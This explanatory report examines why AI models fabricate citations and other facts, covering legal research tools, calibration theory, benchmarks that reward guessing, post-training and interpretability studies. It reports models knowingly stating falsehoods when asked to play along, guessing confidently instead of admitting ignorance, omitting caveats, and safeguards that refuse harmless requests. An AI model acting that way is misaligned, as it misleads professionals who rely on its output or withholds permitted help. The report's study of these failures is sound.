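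A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The disagreement is partly about definitions. By "hallucinations", the executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and the LexisNexis claim holds if it means only that the links lead to real documents.

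Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool that linked to Brown v. Board of Education in response to every question would be free of hallucinations. They are right that lawyers need more than a working link, since most of the 46 errors in Keefe's Florida briefs involved real cases. But under their definition, the figures of 17 and 33 percent are not rates of invented cases, so they are not comparable to the 55 percent that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5.

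The rates also depend on the questions. An earlier Stanford study, which LLRX also summarises, found that GPT-4 hallucinated on 58 percent of its legal questions, 15 points more than in this test. Magesh and colleagues included questions they expected models to struggle with, such as those about overturned cases or with false premises, so the rate for a lawyer's ordinary questions could be lower. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not have picked the ones the tools got wrong.

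The study's main weakness is now its age. It appeared in 2025 but tested products that had launched between October 2023 and January 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason. The old figures are still cited as current. In June 2026, for example, UNC Law Library used them to support the statement that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". Such systems plausibly still hallucinate, but the study doesn't show how often the 2026 versions do.

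### Briefs that cite real cases

More recently, Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, tested briefs written by AI models, using court opinions and filings from the non-profit Free Law Project. In part of the test, the models could search Free Law Project's case law. Hicks, who writes for Free Law Project, reports that the cases cited in these briefs are real. But even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

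The test suggests that models with good search tools now make errors of judgement, such as conceding a point unnecessarily or dropping an argument, where older models made up authorities. These errors are not fabrications, but they could still lose the client the case. Hicks gives no rates, so the size of the shift is unclear.

Harvey's other published test is an even weaker guide to everyday error rates. Toulme (2026), in *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, describes a set of US case law problems that Harvey and its partner Snorkel AI selected because leading models could not solve them even with web search. Such a set is useful for tracking progress, but a high failure rate follows from the way the problems were selected.

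Thomson Reuters (2026) has its own test, CoCoBench. In one task, an AI agent receives a complaint in an antitrust case and must research the law and write a memo for the client. The company argues that a score made up of yes-or-no criteria misses some failures that an experienced attorney reading the memo would notice. The Stanford researchers make a similar argument about links that work but don't support the answer. Harvey and Thomson Reuters both have products to sell, and a test that shows how hard legal work is can help sell specialist tools.

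### What raises or lowers the rate

Topic familiarity has the best support of any factor. Linardon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for references on mental health conditions that get different amounts of attention. According to Naser, the model fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depressive disorder, compared with 28 to 29 percent on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Naser's own audit, all ten models did worse on recent work than on classics. The share of references scoring below 80 points ranged from 26.6 percent in language processing and AI to 50.1 percent in structural engineering. The gradient in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment shows that search weakens this effect but does not remove it.

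Some of the difference between fields could come from the catalogues. If they cover structural engineering less well than AI, more real structural engineering papers will look invented. A guessed title is also more likely to resemble a real one in a field with thousands of papers on the same subject. But neither explanation easily accounts for the gap between highly cited and new papers in the BibTeX test, because the researchers knew which papers they had asked for.

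There is less evidence on how the specificity of a question affects the references. Naser cites a study of GPT-3.5 by Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), which found that the model's economics references became less reliable as the prompts grew more specialised. This is consistent with the effect of familiarity, but the two are hard to separate because narrower questions usually have fewer papers written about them. Either way, experts are at a disadvantage, because they rarely need a model to find the famous papers in their field, and models are most likely to fabricate references when asked for obscure ones.

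Newer models usually fabricate less, but there are exceptions. Fabrication fell sharply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in Walters and Wilder's test, but only from 69 to 58 percent on legal questions. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini by 34 points under the stricter matching rule and by 7 under the looser one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 under both rules. Naser suggests several possible causes, including that the developer never tested for citation accuracy, but has no data to choose between them.

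A model's size may affect its error rate more consistently than its age does. Naser tested two pairs of models, each pair from the same generation: Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. The larger model in each pair made fewer errors, whichever threshold he used. However, he tested only two such pairs and did not include the largest models.

There is strong evidence that retrieval reduces invented sources, but weaker evidence that it helps get the details right. Szeider's comparison isolates the effect of retrieval best, because the same model did the same task with different access to the database. The Stanford comparison isolates it less well, because the commercial tools differed from plain GPT-4 in more than retrieval and the researchers could not see how they worked.

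There is little direct evidence that requiring a fixed number of sources causes models to fabricate them. Naser's prompt always asked for at least eight papers, so his audit cannot show whether models fabricate less when they are allowed to list fewer. The GPT-5 models had the lowest error rates and also gave the fewest references, possibly because they stopped when they could recall no more papers. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a test of 13 models by Xu and colleagues (2026), which found no consistent relationship between error rates and batch size, presumably the number of references requested at once. A proper test would compare "list eight papers" with "list up to eight, or none" on the same topics.

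### Why experiments find more errors than audits of published papers

Zhao and colleagues note that experiments from 2023 to 2025 found hallucination rates between 19.9 and 91.4 percent. Their own audit estimated that 0.21 to 1.91 percent of references in the four archives were invented in August 2025. The two sets of figures do not conflict, because the experiments count only what a model wrote, while a published reference list also includes papers that the authors found and read themselves. Authors also remove some of the fakes before they submit. Roughly:

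published rate = share of references that a model supplied × share of those that are invented × share of the inventions that nobody catches

If models supplied 5 percent of references and invented a fifth of those, and authors missed a quarter of the inventions, the published rate would be 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.25 percent, close to the 0.27 percent estimated for PubMed Central. The rate would be the same if models supplied 20 percent of references and invented a twentieth of them. Readers therefore can't infer from the published rate how careful authors are or how often their tools invent sources.

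The experiments also tend to set harder conditions than a careful author would. In many of them, the model must produce a whole list of references from memory, without search, while an author may paste in a paper and ask the model only to format the reference. Zhao and colleagues consider the experimental rates a likely upper bound on the rates in print, because the experiments leave out human checking. That seems right for published papers as a whole, though an author who asks an old model about an obscure topic and checks nothing could still get a reference list as bad as any in the experiments.

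Differences in scoring widen the gap further. The audit checked only whether titles matched, while Naser's stricter rule could reject a reference with a slightly altered title and the wrong year.

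## Why training to predict text produces confident guesses

A model that has read millions of real citations also writes false ones, though it could in principle repeat only the real ones. Part of the reason is statistical, and would hold even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes certain kinds of false statement. Later work adds that most tests of language models reward a guess over "I don't know".

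### Facts with no pattern behind them

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is the statement that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from examples and then check a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out what Wilkins ate from reading about other people's lunches.

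The setting is deliberately easy for the model, with a world that doesn't change, at most one arbitrary fact per document, and no falsehoods in the training text. The proof also requires that false claims of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones, and that the training text give no hint about which of the claims missing from it are true.

Finally, the model has to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to what a model writes. If a calibrated model produces each claim in some group once per million documents, those claims should appear in real text once per million documents on average. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for matching the frequencies in real text.

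The Good-Turing method estimates how much the training text leaves out. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with 200 people's birthdays mentioned once each and 100 famous people's birthdays mentioned eight times each. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it was the only one for that person, which would leave no record of the birthday in the remaining text. The next birthday that somebody writes about is in much the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20 percent chance that the collection lacks it.

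A calibrated model trained on this collection should therefore make about 20 percent of its birthday statements about birthdays that are not in the collection. It has no information about which of those dates are right, so nearly all of those statements will be false. The model may have memorised all 200 birthdays that appear once, and the theorem uses them only to estimate how many others are missing.

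The 20 percent is a share of mentions, but two thirds of the people in the example appear only once. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should therefore expect a higher error rate.

With at least 99 percent probability, according to Kalai and Vempala:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true claims ÷ false claims) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. If the once-seen share is 20 percent, calibration is perfect, there are a million false claims for every true one, and n is a million, the lower limit on the hallucination rate is 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3 percent. No proof could raise this limit much, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds the once-seen share.

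### From judging statements to writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) fits this result into a more general argument. It compares writing with deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from wrong ones, so a model that is bad at telling them apart will write some wrong ones.

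To make the comparison exact, they imagine a test in which half the statements come from real text, which they assume is all valid, and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities do the sorting. A statement counts as valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The version in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the result as:

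err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − V/E − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | Share of the model's output that is wrong |
| err_IIV | Share of statements that the model misclassifies in the test ("IIV" is short for "is it valid") |
| V | Number of valid statements |
| E | Number of plausible but wrong statements |
| δ | Difference between the model's output and real text in how often statements above the 1/E threshold appear |

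The factor of 2 arises because real text supplies only half of the test. Suppose the model gives low probabilities to valid statements that make up 40 percent of real text. It then misclassifies 40 percent of the valid half, or 20 percent of the whole test. If the model is calibrated, low-probability statements must also make up 40 percent of its output. Valid statements can account for little of that 40 percent, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. Nearly all of it must therefore be errors, so the error rate is about twice the 20 percent misclassification rate.

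The next two terms reduce the limit. V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5 percent. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because if it were large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would be enough to improve its predictions.

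The inequality explains why models rarely misspell words but often get obscure dates wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and use to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. Other people's birthdays do not help it judge whether a birthday it has never seen is correct. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the problem, because the proof already allows for them.

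### A page number, a clause and a dose

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues extend the once-seen result to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. The error rate is at least the once-seen share minus 2/E, a miscalibration term, and a term that shrinks as the training text grows. E is now the number of possible wrong answers to a question.

The table below uses invented inputs for illustration. It assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated and that 20 percent of facts of each kind appear once in a very large training text. The last column gives the model's error rate if it guesses at random whenever it hasn't seen the answer.

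| Item | Plausible wrong answers | 2/E | Lower limit | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page on which a court decision starts | 1,000 | 0.2% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Clause of a technical standard | 200 | 1% | 19.0% | 19.9% |
| Dose of a rarely used drug | 8 | 25% | None | 17.8% |

The theorem guarantees nothing about the dose because there are too few possible wrong answers. This weakness in the proof is no reason to trust the dose, since a model that picks one of nine doses at random will still be wrong eight times in nine.

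Page numbers fit the theorem's assumptions best, since no one could work out from the parties in Varghese which page a report of their case would begin on. Clause numbers, however, follow the order of subjects in a standard, and doses tend to resemble those of similar drugs. A model can learn some of these patterns and do better than random guessing, which should lower the error rate but also makes the remaining errors more plausible.

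### Facts that are not rare

Kalai and Vempala point out that the once-seen argument does not explain invented references very well. Authors and institutions want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, a university page and several indexes. By this reasoning, few references appear only once in the training text, and the theorem does not imply that models must invent them.

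The same objection applies to the usual dose of a common drug, which many formularies, leaflets and textbooks repeat. If a model gets that dose wrong, rarity is unlikely to be the reason. Developers remove duplicates from training text, which could make some facts rarer there than on the web, but hardly enough to make a standard dose appear only once.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may cause fabricated references. A neural network stores references less reliably than a database of titles built from the same text. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 garbled details even of papers with hundreds of citations, which are unlikely to have appeared only once in the training text. The theory offers a broad explanation, that the model is poorly suited to the task, but does not predict how often such errors should occur.

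Unusual questions can also cause errors. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. Schwartz's request for cases may have been similar. If no court had ruled the way he wanted, the model could only decline, cite something less helpful or invent a case. Models can also learn errors from their training text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer can be a familiar misconception rather than a random guess.

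### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining and nothing more. They describe a system that never hallucinates, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system isn't calibrated, because it doesn't match the distribution of real text. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* as a claim that nobody can fix the problem.

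It is also hard to tell whether a given model meets the theorem's condition, which is calibration over claims, not words. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated over words but produced mostly gibberish. The same fact can be stated in many ways, so measuring calibration over claims requires adding up the probabilities of all of them, which Kalai and Vempala say is intractable for many models. Their evidence that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training comes from a multiple-choice test, and they note that this is not the kind of calibration they study. The 2025 argument requires only the weaker condition on δ. Estimating δ is easy with samples of the training text, but outsiders rarely have those for commercial models.

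Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They keep Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions and consider any model that sometimes innovates, meaning that it produces statements absent from its training text. Suppose the text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. If the model spreads its probability over many of them, most of those statements will be false, and if it concentrates on a few, it will almost certainly pick the wrong ones.

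Suppose there are 10,000 unseen statements for every possible fact. Their main bound then implies, with 99 percent probability, that at least 99 percent of what the model produces beyond its training text is false, however much text it had. In this setting, the model can avoid these errors entirely only by never saying anything new.

A lawyer or doctor would find such a model useless, because every brief and clinical note contains new sentences. But the proof assumes all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for page numbers but wrong for conclusions that follow from known rules. It also counts a true sentence as a hallucination if the source of the training text could not have produced it. Das and Srivastava tested tiny models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the judges decided only whether each new sentence could be a review, not whether it was true.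 Innovation and hallucination rates rose and fell closely together, but this is weak evidence about large models. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

Retrieval weakens the statistical argument considerably. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model should contradict or add to a document it has been given, because software that can check the output against the document can filter out the errors. This applies to an AI scribe with a transcript and to a model reading a datasheet, so the invented findings in clinical notes and the misread voltages in Qiao and Dick's tests need some other explanation. When a search finds nothing, the model must either report that or guess, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading still favours guessing.

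### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, it earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better choice whenever it has any chance of being right.

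Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has AI graders rate answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. An answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a partly invented answer may score higher than an honest refusal.

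The effect shows up in two OpenAI models that they tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 percent and o4-mini scored 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly every question, but only about one in ten of its additional answers was right, so it had been sensible to decline most of those questions.

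The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one, familiar from school exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. They would choose a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when c is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. The table shows the expected score for answering, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

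| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60 percent confident in an answer should give it if an error loses one point, but abstain if an error loses nine. Some benchmarks have used such penalties, but most didn't mention them in the questions. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain when the stakes are high. They also want to add penalties to the benchmarks developers already care about, because separate hallucination tests get little attention.

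Penalties would not remove all errors, although the published summary of a talk by Vempala (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, presents this scoring as a way to eliminate hallucinations. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would still be wrong almost one time in ten on answers that barely pass. It would also state any misconception it was sure of.

### Tests of the proposal

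In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried stated penalties on four models, again using SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree, to see whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | With safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
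| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top a leaderboard would leave it out. With the stated penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score. The researchers also report a gain when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, but in that test they changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That gain is therefore weaker support for the proposal.

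The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether developers would build more cautious models if leaderboards changed.

Researchers disagree about whether training can produce a model that adjusts to any stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues think a single model may be best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which describes an attempt to train such a model, cites an argument that limited capacity prevents one model from handling every penalty. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that training models to abstain has reduced hallucination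 but ties each model to a single rate of answering. It proposes training only for accuracy and using a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to show.

A model that abstains more often can hallucinate less, but it also leaves more questions unanswered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models with the same share of acceptable answers, 38.8 percent. Llama-3.1-8B abstained more often and hallucinated on 30 percent of the questions, against 58.7 percent for Gemma-2-9B. But three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions or more, which users may not accept.

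Professional documents raise a further difficulty because they contain many facts. If a brief has 20 citations and the model is 95 percent sure of each, independently, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Each citation would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9, but such briefs would contain one false citation on average. Applying that threshold to the whole document instead would make the model refuse to write almost any long brief. The model would need a much stricter threshold for each item and the ability to leave a single page number or dose blank.

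The right penalty for an error also depends on how much harm the error would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the model usually has to estimate the potential harm itself.

The arithmetic shows that common benchmarks favour guessing, but not how much of today's fabrication results from them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the responsibility on benchmarks that the whole field shares. A developer can also penalise errors in its own training, whatever public leaderboards reward.

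## Why safety training does not remove fabrication

A chatbot can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and, a minute later, invent a court case for a legal brief. Its developer trained it to be both safe and honest, but the training worked only for the first request. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong.

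### Three aims of post-training

Post-training aims to make a model harmless, helpful and honest, but these aims can conflict. When a user asks how to make a nerve agent, being helpful conflicts with being harmless, and developers train models to put harmlessness first. A request for a complete brief, clinical note or specification usually raises no safety concern, but helpfulness can still conflict with honesty.

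Suppose a lawyer asks for a motion with five supporting cases and the model can recall only two. Citing those two and noting the gap would be honest, but the motion would look unfinished, and adding three invented cases would make it look ready to file. The same conflict arises when a note template has a field for a dose the doctor never mentioned, or when a specification needs a bolt's load rating and nobody supplied the datasheet.

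Anthropic's test results suggest that refusing harmful requests and avoiding fabrication can improve separately, so how well a model does the first is a poor guide to how often it invents things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Yet it misrepresented files and earlier messages less often than its predecessors, and it abstained less on factual questions than Mythos 5. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more harmless ones.

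### Refusals follow the kind of request

To teach refusal, developers show a model many dangerous requests together with the responses they want, and the model learns what such requests look like. But a request for a case on whether bankruptcy pauses a filing deadline looks the same even if no such case exists, and its wording doesn't indicate what the model learned in pretraining.

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show that caution can have little to do with what a model knows. They respond to the topic of a request, such as biology or cybersecurity, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes block harmless requests. When they trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only 56 percent when safety refusals counted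 as failures. The higher score apparently includes the older model's answers, so the safeguards must have blocked many questions that even the weaker model could answer correctly.

This is indirect evidence about refusal training, because programs outside the model do much of the screening. But it shows that a system can be extremely cautious on some subjects and still be no better at detecting that it has no source for a page number.

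### Raters may prefer a complete answer

Developers also train models on ratings. People or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater without time to check a citation may well prefer an answer with a full reference to one that says it has none.

There is some evidence for this preference. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined collections of human ratings used in post-training and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty. WildBench's scoring can also favor text that doesn't express uncertainty.

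Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* attributes confident inventions in microbiology to training on ratings, but does not measure the effect. Its example is species names, which follow a strict international format, so an invented one looks right at a glance and raters would struggle to catch it. Invented case citations and clause numbers look right for the same reason.

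None of this shows how much fabrication raters cause. To measure that, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on ratings that differ only in how they treat answers that admit missing information, then count the citations each copy invents.

### Post-training can weaken calibration

An older explanation, from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, is that post-training made the model noticeably worse at judging its own answers. OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.007, or less than one percentage point, before post-training and 0.074 after it.

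The result does not prove that safety training causes hallucination, although it is often cited as proof. It comes from one early model, GPT-4, on a multiple-choice test where the right answer is always among the options. Kalai and Vempala's theorem also counts against that claim, because a model can learn to decline by departing from calibration. The effect depends on the direction of the departure, and the multiple-choice results don't show how GPT-4's departure affected invented references.

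### Training on facts the model lacks

Developers can also encourage fabrication by accident. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on short factual questions, varying how many of them the model could already answer correctly.

The model learned the unfamiliar answers slowly. Its errors on questions it had previously answered correctly increased roughly in proportion to the number of new answers it learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage. A likely reason for the errors is that each unfamiliar example also teaches the model to give a specific answer when nothing in its memory supports one.

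This matters for a firm that wants to fine-tune a model on its own precedents or product data, because the training might make the model more likely to guess instead of teaching it the new facts. The experiment used an older model and one-line trivia answers, though, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a legal drafting tool built in 2026.

### A signal for familiar names

These explanations do not draw on the model's internal workings, but researchers have also studied the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks each list into a small number of components, called features, many of which are active only when the text involves a particular concept.

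*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found features inside a model that distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. One set is active for a familiar athlete or film, and another for an unfamiliar one. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" features while the model was running, it declined questions about people it could recall facts about. When they strengthened the "known" features, it invented details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

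Researchers found features in base models that seem to track what the model knows, and changing them also altered refusals in the chat versions. This suggests that post-training connected an existing signal to the habit of declining.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the default and allow an answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. According to Anthropic's researchers, his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model had no title of his to give, so it produced a likely one.

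Researchers tested the mechanism with Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. Normally the model declined to say which sport he played. When they switched on the "known answer" features, it said he played chess. So these features can cause an invented answer, rather than merely accompany one.

The intervention shows what the model can do when a feature is forced to an unusual strength, but ordinary fabrications may arise in other ways. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Naming a sport also takes a single word, whereas a brief may need twenty citations, each with several details that could be missing.

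Still, the mechanism fits some of what the audits found. The invented references that Zhao and colleagues identified tend to carry the names of researchers who publish a lot. This would make sense if familiar names suppress refusals, though familiar names may also just be more probable words. Requests for legal research may be riskier still. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for federal decisions about an airline's bankruptcy. Such a request would not activate a signal for an unknown entity, because every name in it is familiar and it does not name the missing case.

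### Lie, mistake or indifference

In ordinary usage, a lie requires the speaker to believe that what they assert is false. Researchers can apply a version of that definition to models. The MASK test records a model's answer about a claim without pressure, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure from a user or the operator's instructions.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 stated falsehoods when told to play along more often than other recent Claude models did. It would write, for example, that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but went ahead, partly because the request seemed "low-harm". This is about as close to lying as current tests can show. The result doesn't transfer directly to invented legal cases, because most lawyers who receive one have not told the model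 to make it up.

For most invented citations, the model probably has no correct answer it could have given instead. GPT-5-mini was rarely right when Kalai and colleagues made it guess, and in Niimi's test GPT-4.1 often got the volume and page wrong even for famous papers.

But a model that lacks a fact can still contain information that the fact is missing. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked early models for references and then asked, separately, who had written each paper. For real papers, the models often gave the correct authors. For invented ones, they tended to give a different list each time. This inconsistency could help identify invented references, but it did not stop the models from writing them.

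*Abstention geometry*, a forum post about Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reports a similar split. The model had a clear internal representation of whether a question could be answered, but this was separate from its tendency to abstain. The post uses the theological term "vincible ignorance" for going wrong when one could have known better. This is an informal write-up about one small model, but it agrees with Ferrando's account, in which post-training has to connect the signal to the behaviour and may do so only partly.

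A third view is that models are indifferent to truth. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that its output fits Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The definition describes Schwartz's exchange well, because ChatGPT said Varghese was real in the same tone it would have used for a real case. It fits newer models less well, because many of them decline far more often to answer questions they would get wrong.

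A commentary on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* rejects the description of Claude as "skeptical" by default. It instead describes the system as starting with a high probability of refusing, which signals for known entities can override. This description is more accurate, and it raises the practical question of what determines the strength of the override.

The evidence seems to best fit a mixture of the second and third views. The model lacks the citation and often has some internal signal of this, but the signal is too weak or too poorly connected to stop the model from continuing fluently. If that is right, tests for deception will miss most fabricated citations, and better sources or better use of the signal should help more.

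Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5.1 transcripts with a tool that translates the model's internal states into sentences. In some cases, the internal state marked a caveat as important but the response left it out. Monitoring had already flagged the cases reviewed, and most involved an early version of the model, so they show that this happens but not how often. In a signed document, an omitted warning may matter as much as a false citation.

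### Current scores

The most useful current test of guessing comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of factual questions in fields that include law, health and engineering, which models answer without access to search. The prompt, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells them to be clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". One sample question asks for the year in which a philosopher introduced a particular phrase. Like a page number, that year is hard for a model to work out from general knowledge.

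The company reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate has a less obvious definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 50 percent (10 ÷ 20). One that gets 20 right and 40 wrong has the same rate (40 ÷ 80), though it gives four times as many wrong answers. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer. To estimate how many errors to expect, a reader also needs the share of questions the model gets right.

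The table converts the published scores into wrong answers per 100 questions. The accuracy and net scores for the Gemini and GPT models come from Artificial Analysis snapshots taken in March and April 2026. Those for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for Fable 5.2 come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
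| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 43 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 43 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79 | 12 | 67 | 57% |

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave about 15 more wrong answers per 100. Someone choosing on accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5.5, even though it guessed far more. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but also guessed more, and the two changes cancelled out almost exactly.

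The same thing happened when the benchmark was new. In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led it with only 36 percent accuracy, because it gave few wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro then overtook it by answering more questions correctly, while its tendency to guess stayed the same. In 2026 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5, too, tended to answer more often when uncertain.

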